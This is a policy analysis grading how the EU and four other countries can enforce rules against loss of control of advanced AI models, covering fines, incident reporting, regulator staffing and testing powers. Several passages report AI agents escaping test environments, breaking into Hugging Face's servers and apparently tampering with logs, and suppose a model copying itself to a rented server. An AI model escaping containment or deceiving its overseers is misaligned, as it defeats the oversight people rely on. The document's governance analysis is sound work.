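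Misleading the Commission would be riskier. *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, on ai-act-law.eu, lets the Commission fine a company that intentionally or negligently gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is the same as for breaking the safety duties, and it also applies to a company that refuses access to its model or ignores a measure the Commission has requested.

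Gardhouse and colleagues identify some limits on these powers. The Commission cannot use physical force, so it needs help from national authorities if a company refuses entry, and those authorities have no power over a building in San Francisco. The Act gives individuals no right to sue a company for breaking it, so nobody else can easily step in if the AI Office does nothing. The Act explicitly tells authorities to respond to serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as CV-sorting programs, but it lets the Commission decide whether to act after one involving a general-purpose model, even if the model has escaped its developer's control.

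Taking a model off the market is the strongest of the five powers, but it works better against dangerous products than against loss of control. It would keep the model from European customers, but the developer could still run it in-house in California. If the model had been released openly, nobody could recall the copies people had already downloaded. The developer's home government could go further and order the developer to switch the model off.

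### Would a fine deter?

The maximum fine is the higher of two amounts:

maximum fine = the larger of 3% × worldwide annual turnover and EUR 15 million

The maximum fine is EUR 15 million or 3% of annual turnover, whichever is higher. The two are equal at a turnover of EUR 500 million. For any bigger company, the maximum is about 11 days' revenue.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of roughly $400 billion in 2025. If the Commission counted the whole group, the maximum fine in 2026 would be:

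0.03 × $400 billion = $12 billion

That is a lot of money even for Alphabet, but whether it deters depends on what the company would gain by breaking the rules and how likely it thinks a fine is. Consider a company that earns all its revenue from AI and is deciding whether to delay a new model for a month to finish its safety work. Most customers would keep paying for the old model, so suppose the delay costs a tenth of one month's revenue. As a share of the year's revenue, that is:

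1/10 × 1/12 ≈ 0.83%

A company that cared only about money would accept this cost to avoid the maximum fine of 3% of annual revenue only if it put the chance of being fined that much above about 28% (0.83 ÷ 3). The Commission has not fined anyone under these rules yet, so most companies would probably put the chance much lower. A four-month delay would cost 3.3% of annual revenue, so even a certain fine would be cheaper than waiting.

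The threat of losing the European market may be more effective than a fine. If a company made a fifth of its sales in the EU, a two-month ban would cost it 1/5 × 2/12, or about 3.3% of annual revenue, which is more than the maximum fine of 3% of turnover. The ban could also last longer. Fines are better suited to getting honest answers, because answering a letter truthfully usually costs very little compared with the maximum fine.

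Timing also weakens enforcement. Most of the known incidents of 2026, including the breach of Hugging Face, happened before 2 August, so a company would have a strong argument against a retroactive penalty. The Commission can still act on failures that continued after that date. It can also act on misleading answers to its questions about earlier incidents, and the first fine might well be for one of those answers.

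### Alerts from the Scientific Panel

The Commission can also get warnings from outside. In June 2026 it appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts for two-year terms (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). One of the panel's main jobs is to alert the AI Office to systemic risks.

An alert from the scientific panel needs a simple majority, which is 31 votes if all 60 members take part, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The alert must name the provider's contact, set out the relevant facts and give reasons. The Commission can then request information, evaluate the model, ask for measures or designate the model as having systemic risk. The panel can also seek information itself with the support of a third of its members.

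The panel gives the EU some protection against a regulator that is too cautious or lacks expertise, since many of its members study these risks. But an alert allows the Commission to act without obliging it to. The members also have other jobs, and assembling a majority could take longer than the three days in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, so the panel is better placed to warn about a trend than to respond to an emergency. The European Commission reports that the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, models that are becoming harder to monitor and AI that improves itself. The panel does not appear to have issued a public alert.

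The AI Office has also launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a way for firms that build on a model to report its provider. The whistleblower tool may be the most valuable for preventing loss of control, because early warnings usually appear inside the provider.

### The record so far

The AI Office's first formal requests, dated 24 August, were each titled "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55.

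Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, told Euractiv that week that the safety questions covered how companies protect their models and infrastructure, including against theft by people or by AI. They also covered how much access outside evaluators get, what companies do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. The Commission sent these questions to some developers of the most advanced models but not all, because it was already in close contact with others. More than 30 companies received a separate set of questions about copyright, so that figure doesn't show how many were asked about safety.

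Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that Virkkunen gave the Scientific Panel more detail on 9 October. The security questions included whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. This question bears directly on loss of control, and two of OpenAI's models had shown in July why regulators needed to ask it.

A few days later, Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and said several Chinese companies had also received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). The Commission is therefore not limiting its questions to companies that signed the Code. In the same interview, Virkkunen suggested that industry warnings about human extinction could be partly marketing, and said the risks were for now mainly in cybersecurity. Loss of control may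 therefore get less attention at the top of the Commission than at the AI Office, although the break-ins were both a cybersecurity problem and a loss of control.

On 14 October, Virkkunen said in a speech in Dublin that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules". The same day, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission as investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins. The known steps are all requests for information, so "investigating" may mean nothing more formal than that.

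According to a report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission was still asking both companies in November how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how they had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about evidence that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

These questions partly avoid the dispute over whether the Act covers tests of unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell advanced models in the EU, so the Commission can ask about their current safety practices without first proving that every break-in fell under the Act. If a company refused to answer, arguing that its tests were exempt, the EU's courts would probably have to decide whether they were. Neither company seems to have refused publicly.

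The AI Office asked the right questions within weeks and then asked for more, which is a reasonable start. But so far it depends on what the companies tell it, and a written answer about containment is weak evidence. OpenAI had already promised isolated environments in its published framework when its agents got out. The obvious next step is for the AI Office to get access to a model and test it, or to have independent experts examine the company's test environment.

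Three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell are among the backers of an open letter to the EU's national leaders. They want the Commission to follow up its requests with all its powers, from evaluations to fines and market removal. They also want the EU to be able to verify what companies declare, such as their computing power use and test results.

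It would be unfair to expect a fine after only four months, because the Commission has to build cases that can survive in court. But it can evaluate a model without proving that anyone broke the law, and an evaluation quickly loses value if it is delayed. By the time the AI Office has finished exchanging letters about one model, the company may already be selling the next.

### Too few people

Stan reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before the powers took effect. In *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on*, Pisonero Hernández cites a parliamentary reply in which Virkkunen put the AI safety unit's staff at more than 40, most of them with technical backgrounds. The difference may come from the dates or from who counts as part of the unit.

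The experts who led the drafting of the Code wanted 100 people in the safety unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole. The AI Office has more than 140 staff, but not all of them count towards the 200, since some of its units promote AI instead of regulating it.

If the rules cover 15 companies, the top of the drafters' estimate, a staff of 36 would provide two or three people per company, and a staff of 100 would provide six or seven. Gardhouse and colleagues note that METR has 30 staff and works almost entirely on the risks of AI agents. But the AI Office's unit has to deal with all the systemic risks, as well as the companies' documents and lawyers.

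Low pay makes it hard to recruit more people. Gardhouse and colleagues compare salaries for technical roles, converted to US dollars and without shares.

| Employer | Typical annual pay for technical roles |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000 to $109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000 to $175,000 |
| METR | $200,000 to $340,000 |
| Leading AI companies' European offices | $241,000 to $422,000 |

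No regulator can match the companies' pay, but the British institute pays well above the AI Office's rates. Gardhouse and colleagues also blame slow recruitment and pressure to balance nationalities. Computing power is another problem, because the Act does not specify how the AI Office will get the machines it needs to test advanced models. The British institute has priority access to national supercomputers.

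A small team can get advice from the panel, and the EU's cybersecurity agency supports the Commission. The team can also request information from a company, which leaves the company to do most of the work. But somebody still has to notice when an answer is wrong. For loss of control, the AI Office needs people who can tell whether a model has recognised a test or whether a sandbox has a flaw, and it has to compete to hire them.

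### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The amendments of July 2026, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed other parts of the Act but did not change these powers or their starting date. The European Commission's *Article 101*, which shows the law as amended, still sets the maximum fine at 3% of turnover.

The Omnibus gave the AI Office more products to supervise. Under a new Article 75a, the office oversees AI systems, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and it gets some of the powers of national market authorities to do so. The change makes sense for preventing loss of control, because a model becomes more dangerous when its developer gives it tools and permissions, and one regulator can now examine these together with the model.

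### Powers on paper and vigilance in use

On paper, the EU's powers over the models that the Act covers deserve a grade of *met*. The Commission can make a company answer questions and give access to its model, require changes, have the model removed from the market, and punish a company that resists. Two assessors could confirm this by reading the Act. The models that the Act may not cover already count against the EU under coverage, so they should not lower this grade too.

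Vigilance is only *partly met* four months after the powers began. The AI Office moved quickly, asked about containment and pressed two leading companies for more. As far as outsiders can tell, it has not tested a model or required a company to change anything, and it lacks the staff to do so routinely. The check covers both whether a state can enforce its rules and whether it does, so the overall grade is *partly met*.

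The EU could be rated *met* without fining anyone, but it would need to evaluate some of the most advanced models itself, follow up on what it finds, and bring the safety unit much closer to 100 people. It should also publish a short account of each case once it closes, with trade secrets removed, because outsiders can currently see how many letters the Commission has sent but not whether they made any company safer.

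## Applying the test to the United States, China, South Korea and the United Kingdom

None of the four countries fully meets any of the five checks. The United States partly meets all five, mainly because of one Californian law. China and South Korea have binding rules that cover some advanced models but barely address loss of control. The United Kingdom has the weakest legal powers of the four, although its government may well be the best in the world at testing models.

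The grades depend on whether each country's own arrangements did the same job as the EU's Code in December 2026, not on whether the country had copied the Code.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 was the first American law on the most advanced models. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). New York's similar RAISE Act reached its final form on 27 March 2026, according to the legislative tracker LegiPlex (2026). The governor of Illinois signed a third law, SB 315, on 6 July, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The New York and Illinois laws do not apply until January 2027, so for now the American grades depend on SB 53 and on the federal government.

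California's SB 53 applies even to models that are never sold, which are the biggest gap in the EU rules' coverage. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model that will take more than 10^26 operations. The law also covers risks from storing a model and using it in-house. It would cover the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face if its training passed that threshold.

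That threshold is ten times the EU's. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would reach it at about 1.1 trillion parameters, and would reach the EU's at about 111 billion. Only a handful of models exceed it today, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. California cannot designate a dangerous model below the threshold. Its Department of Technology will recommend updates every year from 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

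Most of the safety duties apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. A laboratory with no product and billions of dollars from investors would have to report incidents, but it could train a very capable model without writing down how it would keep the model under control.

A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten topics. These include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside assessors, the decision to release a model or use it extensively in-house, and the risk that a model gets around its overseers. The law counts a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" as a catastrophic risk only if a single incident could contribute to more than $1 billion in property damage or to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The Code's definition of loss of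 control has no minimum level of harm.

SB 53 does not require a company's approach to be state of the art, or even good, and it does not require a company to stop if it finds a risk unacceptable. But it does require a company to follow the framework it has published. In this respect California is stricter than the EU, where a company's Framework is only a voluntary commitment. However, a company can reduce its legal exposure by promising less. If it materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so outsiders can at least see when it loosens a limit.

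From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have a yearly independent audit. Under the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state senate passed, the auditor must have no financial interest in the company and must have access to unredacted documents. The audit covers whether the company complied with the law and its own framework, so a company with a lax framework could still get a clean report.

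### Why a harmless escape may go unreported

All three state laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident" and define the term in the same way. It covers four situations:

- someone or something gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury;
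- a model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Suppose a model copies itself to a rented server through a connection someone forgot to close, and the company deletes the copy the next day. Nobody is hurt, so the first three categories do not apply. If the model did not try to hide what it was doing, the fourth does not apply either, and the company has no legal duty to report the copying. A signatory to the EU's Code would have to report it within five days if the Act covered the model.

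The breach of Hugging Face is a harder case. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) check it against each element of the fourth category. They think the agents may have deceived OpenAI, and that the test was arguably not designed to elicit this kind of deception. But they doubt that the breach demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, since it hurt nobody and cost far less than $1 billion. They wrote in July, before outside investigators found that agents had tried to tamper with logs. That finding makes deception easier to prove, but it doesn't settle how much the breach added to catastrophic risk.

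Arnold and Llerena also object that these laws require a report only if a model was deceptive and has become more dangerous, when a regulator often needs the report to find out whether either is true. They would require reports of loss of control even when it does no harm, and of events that reveal unexpected abilities or failures of safety and security.

California gives a company 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York will allow 72 hours from when a company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened (New York State Senate, 2026). Illinois also chose 72 hours. The 72-hour deadlines are shorter than the Code's five days for cybersecurity breaches, but they apply to far fewer events. The reports can also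 contain very little information. California's form has to cover only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether in-house use was involved.

A second channel partly makes up for this. A large developer in California must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from in-house use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The EU has no equally clear duty for models that never reach the market. But California's duty covers only assessments that the developer has made, and Arnold and Llerena point out that a company may skip an assessment, or do it badly, if the law sets no minimum for it. They also criticise limits on sharing this information. New York will expressly let its new office pass the summaries to other parts of government, whereas California's provision on sharing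 mentions only incident reports and reports from employees.

New York's office may adopt further reporting rules that would help safety. It could probably use this power to require reports of near misses, which would improve the American grade without a new statute.

### What the federal government can do

Enforcement of SB 53 is weak. Only California's attorney general can seek civil penalties under the law, and they are capped at $1 million per violation, which Alphabet takes in as revenue about every 80 seconds. Employees who handle catastrophic risks can also sue, but only to protect their rights as whistleblowers. The law doesn't let the state test a model itself or order a company to stop using one. Federal agencies have stronger powers but have used them mainly against other dangers.

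Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to measure models' cyber abilities through a classified process, and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. This access comes earlier than the AI Office normally gets a Model Report. Testing a model's hacking ability also helps to judge whether it could break out of a closed environment, but cannot show whether it would try to.

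The order describes this arrangement as voluntary and rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, says the arrangement provides the basic structure of a workable system but criticises the government for not making it compulsory. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created a permit system without authority from Congress.

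The government then acted much more forcefully than the order suggests. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and allowed them back on 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under government pressure, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted.

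These episodes show that the United States can stop a release within days, which the EU has never done. They are weaker evidence that it is reasonably preventing loss of control, because a developer could not have known beforehand what would satisfy the government. The administration reportedly completed its framework in early August but did not publish it, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls it "voluntary" in name only. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, complained that the government had hired no experts for this work and called the system "almost vibes-based". Export controls are also poorly suited to preventing loss of control, because they restrict who abroad may use a model but let the developer keep running it at home.

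The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests models before release. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have taken part since 2024 and that many other leading companies joined later. Because participation is voluntary, the centre's work supports the grade on testing but is not enough to raise it.

The state laws may not last in their current form. In December 2025 President Trump ordered advisers to work with Congress on a federal law that would override state AI laws, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). SB 53 gives way to federal law where the two conflict. An assessor should therefore grade the United States again if Congress passes such a law.

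### Three federal proposals

Congress has not passed a law on advanced models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. By early December there were three main proposals, which the news site Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

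The best-known bill is the FRONTIER Act. Its sponsors introduced it in July to set uniform national rules on audits, incident reports and catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Transformer reports that the revised version sets no binding federal safety standards.

The other two would go beyond the EU's rules in important ways. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model, which is close to the permit in the International Law Commission's 2001 articles. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would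 not take effect for 18 months.

A serious argument against requiring approval before release is the James Madison Institute's warning that later administrations will use any regulatory choke point as a tool of political power. The events of June make that worry reasonable, though they also show that a government can create a choke point without a statute. Published criteria and a right of appeal would probably protect companies better than the current arrangement. In any case, a bill does not improve a country's grade unless it has passed.

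### China

China has binding rules on AI services, but they mostly deal with dangers other than loss of control. *Global AI Governance Overview* reviews five Chinese instruments, from the Cybersecurity Law to the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The Interim Measures, in force since August 2023, are the most relevant. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the regulator. The Measures set no computing threshold, so they can cover small models as well as large ones. Officials can demand an explanation of a model's training data and methods, and can suspend a service.

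In practice, the assessment mainly covers a chatbot's public output. The rules address illegal content, discrimination, privacy and intellectual property, so a model able to copy itself to another server could still pass. Article 2 also excludes organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. This exempts in-house models more clearly than the EU's rules do, and arguably also exempts a company that only publishes a model's weights for others to run.

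China's government addresses loss of control in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which official cybersecurity bodies first published in 2024 and revised in September 2025. The framework warns that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and compete with people for control, and it recommends keeping people in charge of important decisions. This is more explicit than anything in the articles of the EU's AI Act. But the framework is guidance, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law. It also has none of the Code's risk tiers, Model Reports or deadlines for an assessor to check.

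China could close this gap quickly, because its regulators often turn guidance into technical standards and apply those standards when they review a service. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks, but it does not itself require developers to test for loss of control.

China requires fast reporting, but only for a narrow range of incidents. Since November 2025, most network operators have had at most four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese company and did serious damage, the victim would probably tell the authorities the same day. The authorities might not hear about an agent that escaped its test but did no damage.

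### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act is closer to the EU's approach. It took effect on 22 January 2026 and applies to activities abroad that affect the Korean market or Korean users. Article 32 covers AI systems whose training passes a computing threshold, which a decree sets at 10^26 operations. The decree adds conditions about how advanced the system is and how serious its risks are, so a system that passes the threshold may still not be covered.

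The operator of such a system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results of this work to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Because the duty covers the system's whole life, it could in principle apply during development, but it is unclear how it would work for a model that never becomes part of a product.

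The Act does not name loss of control as a risk, so an operator could assess discrimination and false output thoroughly, say little about a model evading oversight, and argue that it had complied. The Act also does not expressly require operators to stop if the remaining risk is too high, and it sets no deadline for reporting incidents to the ministry.

The ministry can investigate a company and order it to correct or stop a breach. A company that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), though the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. The order matters more than the fine, at least for a Korean company that must keep dealing with the ministry. The fine is too small to affect any decision a foreign developer makes about a model.

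### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no statute on advanced AI models. Its main contribution is the AI Security Institute, which tests models before and after release with the developers' agreement. The institute has produced much of the best public evidence on loss of control, and it pays its staff better and has better computing resources than the EU's AI Office.

Due diligence concerns what a government does, so tests by its own experts should count towards it. These tests may reduce risk more than a law requiring companies to test their own models, because a government institute doesn't profit from a good result. A developer that learns of a serious weakness before release also has good reason to fix it.

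But the British government cannot make a company take part, delay a release or report an escape. General laws on data protection and network security require reports of some break-ins, but would not cover most losses of control that do no harm. Google DeepMind, one of the world's leading developers, has its headquarters in London, so the government cannot fairly justify the lack of a law by saying that Britain only deals with models built elsewhere.

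### The grades and where assessors could disagree

The grades for China and South Korea are the most provisional, since ministries there can change a good deal through standards and decrees.

| Check | United States | China | South Korea | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | **Partly met.** SB 53 covers training and in-house use above 10^26 operations, but most duties apply only to large companies | **Partly met.** Rules cover public services of any size, but not in-house models | **Partly met.** Duties cover a system's whole life, but only above 10^26 operations and with extra conditions | **Not met.** No statute covers advanced models |
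| Testing | **Partly met.** Large companies must follow their published approach, however weak | **Not met.** Required assessments are about content; loss of control appears only in guidance | **Partly met.** Companies must assess risks, but the law does not name loss of control | **Partly met.** The government tests leading models by agreement |
| Decision and safeguards | **Partly met.** Companies must follow their own rules; SB 53 has no duty to stop | **Partly met.** Officials can suspend a public service, mainly over content | **Partly met.** Companies must reduce risks; there is no express duty to stop | **Not met.** Companies decide for themselves |
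| Reporting | **Partly met.** There is a 15-day deadline, but most categories require harm | **Partly met.** Serious cybersecurity incidents have a deadline of hours | **Not met.** Companies must monitor incidents but have no deadline to report them | **Not met.** Only general rules on data and network breaches apply |
| Enforcement | **Partly met.** Fines are small; federal export controls are strong but ad hoc | **Partly met.** Powers are strong, but officials use them mainly for other risks | **Partly met.** The ministry can give orders, but fines are tiny and on hold | **Not met.** The government cannot compel a test or stop a model |

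The United States gets the same five grades as the EU, but their rules differ greatly. SB 53 is better on models that never reach the market, while the EU requires much more on testing, safeguards and reporting. An assessor choosing between two countries with the same grade should read the evidence beside each grade.

The UK's grade for testing, *partly met*, is the easiest to dispute. A strict reading would make it *not met*, because the testing depends on companies' goodwill. *Partly met* is fairer because the government does the testing itself and does it well, but the grade would have to fall if a leading developer stopped co-operating.

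China is hard to assess for a different reason. Its binding rules were hardly written with loss of control in mind, so one assessor could mark it *not met* on every check. Another could argue that a regulator able to keep a chatbot off the market can also keep a dangerous model off it. That argument is reasonable for enforcement and for decisions about public release, but not for testing, because officials can't act on a danger that nobody has looked for.

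The US grade on enforcement depends largely on how an assessor treats the June export controls. An assessor who counts only SB 53 might lower the grade to *not met*, because California cannot order a company to halt a model. Another might want to raise it because the federal government acted quickly, but that is hard to justify when the criteria are unpublished and the legal authority is unclear. South Korea's grade on reporting could rise to *partly met* if the results that companies send to the ministry include recent incidents.

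Most of these disagreements are about whether to count a power designed for another purpose. Assessors can narrow them by asking whether the government has used the power, or publicly said it would, against a model its developer could not control.

### Market size and expert staff

A country without a big market has less influence over foreign developers. The earlier example of a company choosing between a month's delay and punishment shows how much less. The delay would cost the company about 0.83% of its annual revenue. If a country accounts for 1% of the company's sales, a ban there costs:

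1% × (months banned ÷ 12)

The ban would have to last ten months to cost as much as the delay. In the EU, which accounts for a fifth of the company's sales, a two-week ban would be enough.

American states have partly avoided this problem. Crowell & Moring note that the three state laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to users there, which means practically every major developer. Illinois can do this because few companies would want to exclude one state from the American market. An independent country of the same size would have less leverage, though several small countries could gain more by adopting the same rules and acting together.

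Developers' home governments need no market leverage at all, because they have power over the company's offices, staff and computers.

Expertise is harder to find, and even the EU's AI Office struggles to hire enough people. New York will partly address this by making large developers pay the running costs of the office that supervises them. Illinois will also charge them fees, and its audits will move some of the work to outside specialists. Other countries could copy the fees and the audits, but they would still need a few people who could tell whether an auditor had asked the right questions.

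### Access to models built abroad

The British institute's access to models depends on American policy as well as companies' consent. Conner says it is unclear whether the unpublished American framework prevents developers from sharing covered models with foreign governments. If it does, the United Kingdom could lose early access to the models it most needs to test. The June ban on foreign users shows how quickly this could happen.

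Countries that only buy AI have even less access. They cannot inspect a training run in California or Hangzhou, and it would be wasteful for each of them to repeat the same expensive tests. They could still require any developer that wants to sell to them to share the safety documents it has already given another regulator, and to warn them of incidents when it warns that regulator. Such a rule would have helped Australia when OpenAI took a month to report the breach of the country's Medicare statistics portal.

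Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission and member states share information with countries they have confidentiality agreements with. Such an agreement would give a buyer country some of the benefit of the AI Office's work even if it had no AI Office of its own.

This limits what is fair to expect. A country that hosts a leading developer should be able to pass all five checks. One that only buys AI can reasonably rely on tests done elsewhere, but it still needs to know which large data centres are on its territory, have someone ready to receive a warning, and be able to cut off a dangerous service. Its grade on testing would still be *not met*, accompanied by a good explanation.

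Open models make the difference between host and buyer countries less clear. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls work only at certain choke points once a developer has published a model's weights. Buyer countries therefore have a particular interest in what the host requires before a developer publishes weights.

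### A global starting point or a European market rule?

The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter called it a starting point for global standards, and one Illinois bill offers some support for that view. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in February and separate from the state's new law, would treat a developer as meeting its safety requirements if the developer agreed to be bound by those adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act. A legislature can evidently use the EU's work without building its own version of the AI Office.

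The same bill would also protect a developer that publishes safety documents from liability for critical harms, unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. The danger is that a company could then use the EU's rules to avoid liability, even though the Code lets it choose its own risk limits. Other countries should treat compliance with the Code as evidence of care, but let their courts decide whether the company was careful enough.

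California's SB 53 is a rival model to the EU's rules. The state's governor presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and New York and Illinois have followed it closely. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds substantially the same core requirements in all three states' laws. So far, American legislators have copied California's law much more readily than the EU's, which is longer and more demanding. The California approach is therefore easier to spread, but its weak definition of reportable incidents has spread with it.

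For the AI Act, there is a strong case that the EU's standard reflects its own market. The EU passed the Act largely under its power to regulate the internal market. The Act defines systemic risk partly by a model's impact on that market, and the duties depend on a company offering its model there. A government mainly concerned about an accident in a domestic laboratory would not start with whether a model is on the market.

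The objection has less force against the Code. A company in Seoul or London could write the same scenarios, run the same tests, treat its model as a possible insider threat and justify its decision to an authority, even if it had no European customers. Another country could require these steps from the start of training, as California does with its own duties, and also require developers to report a short list of near misses.
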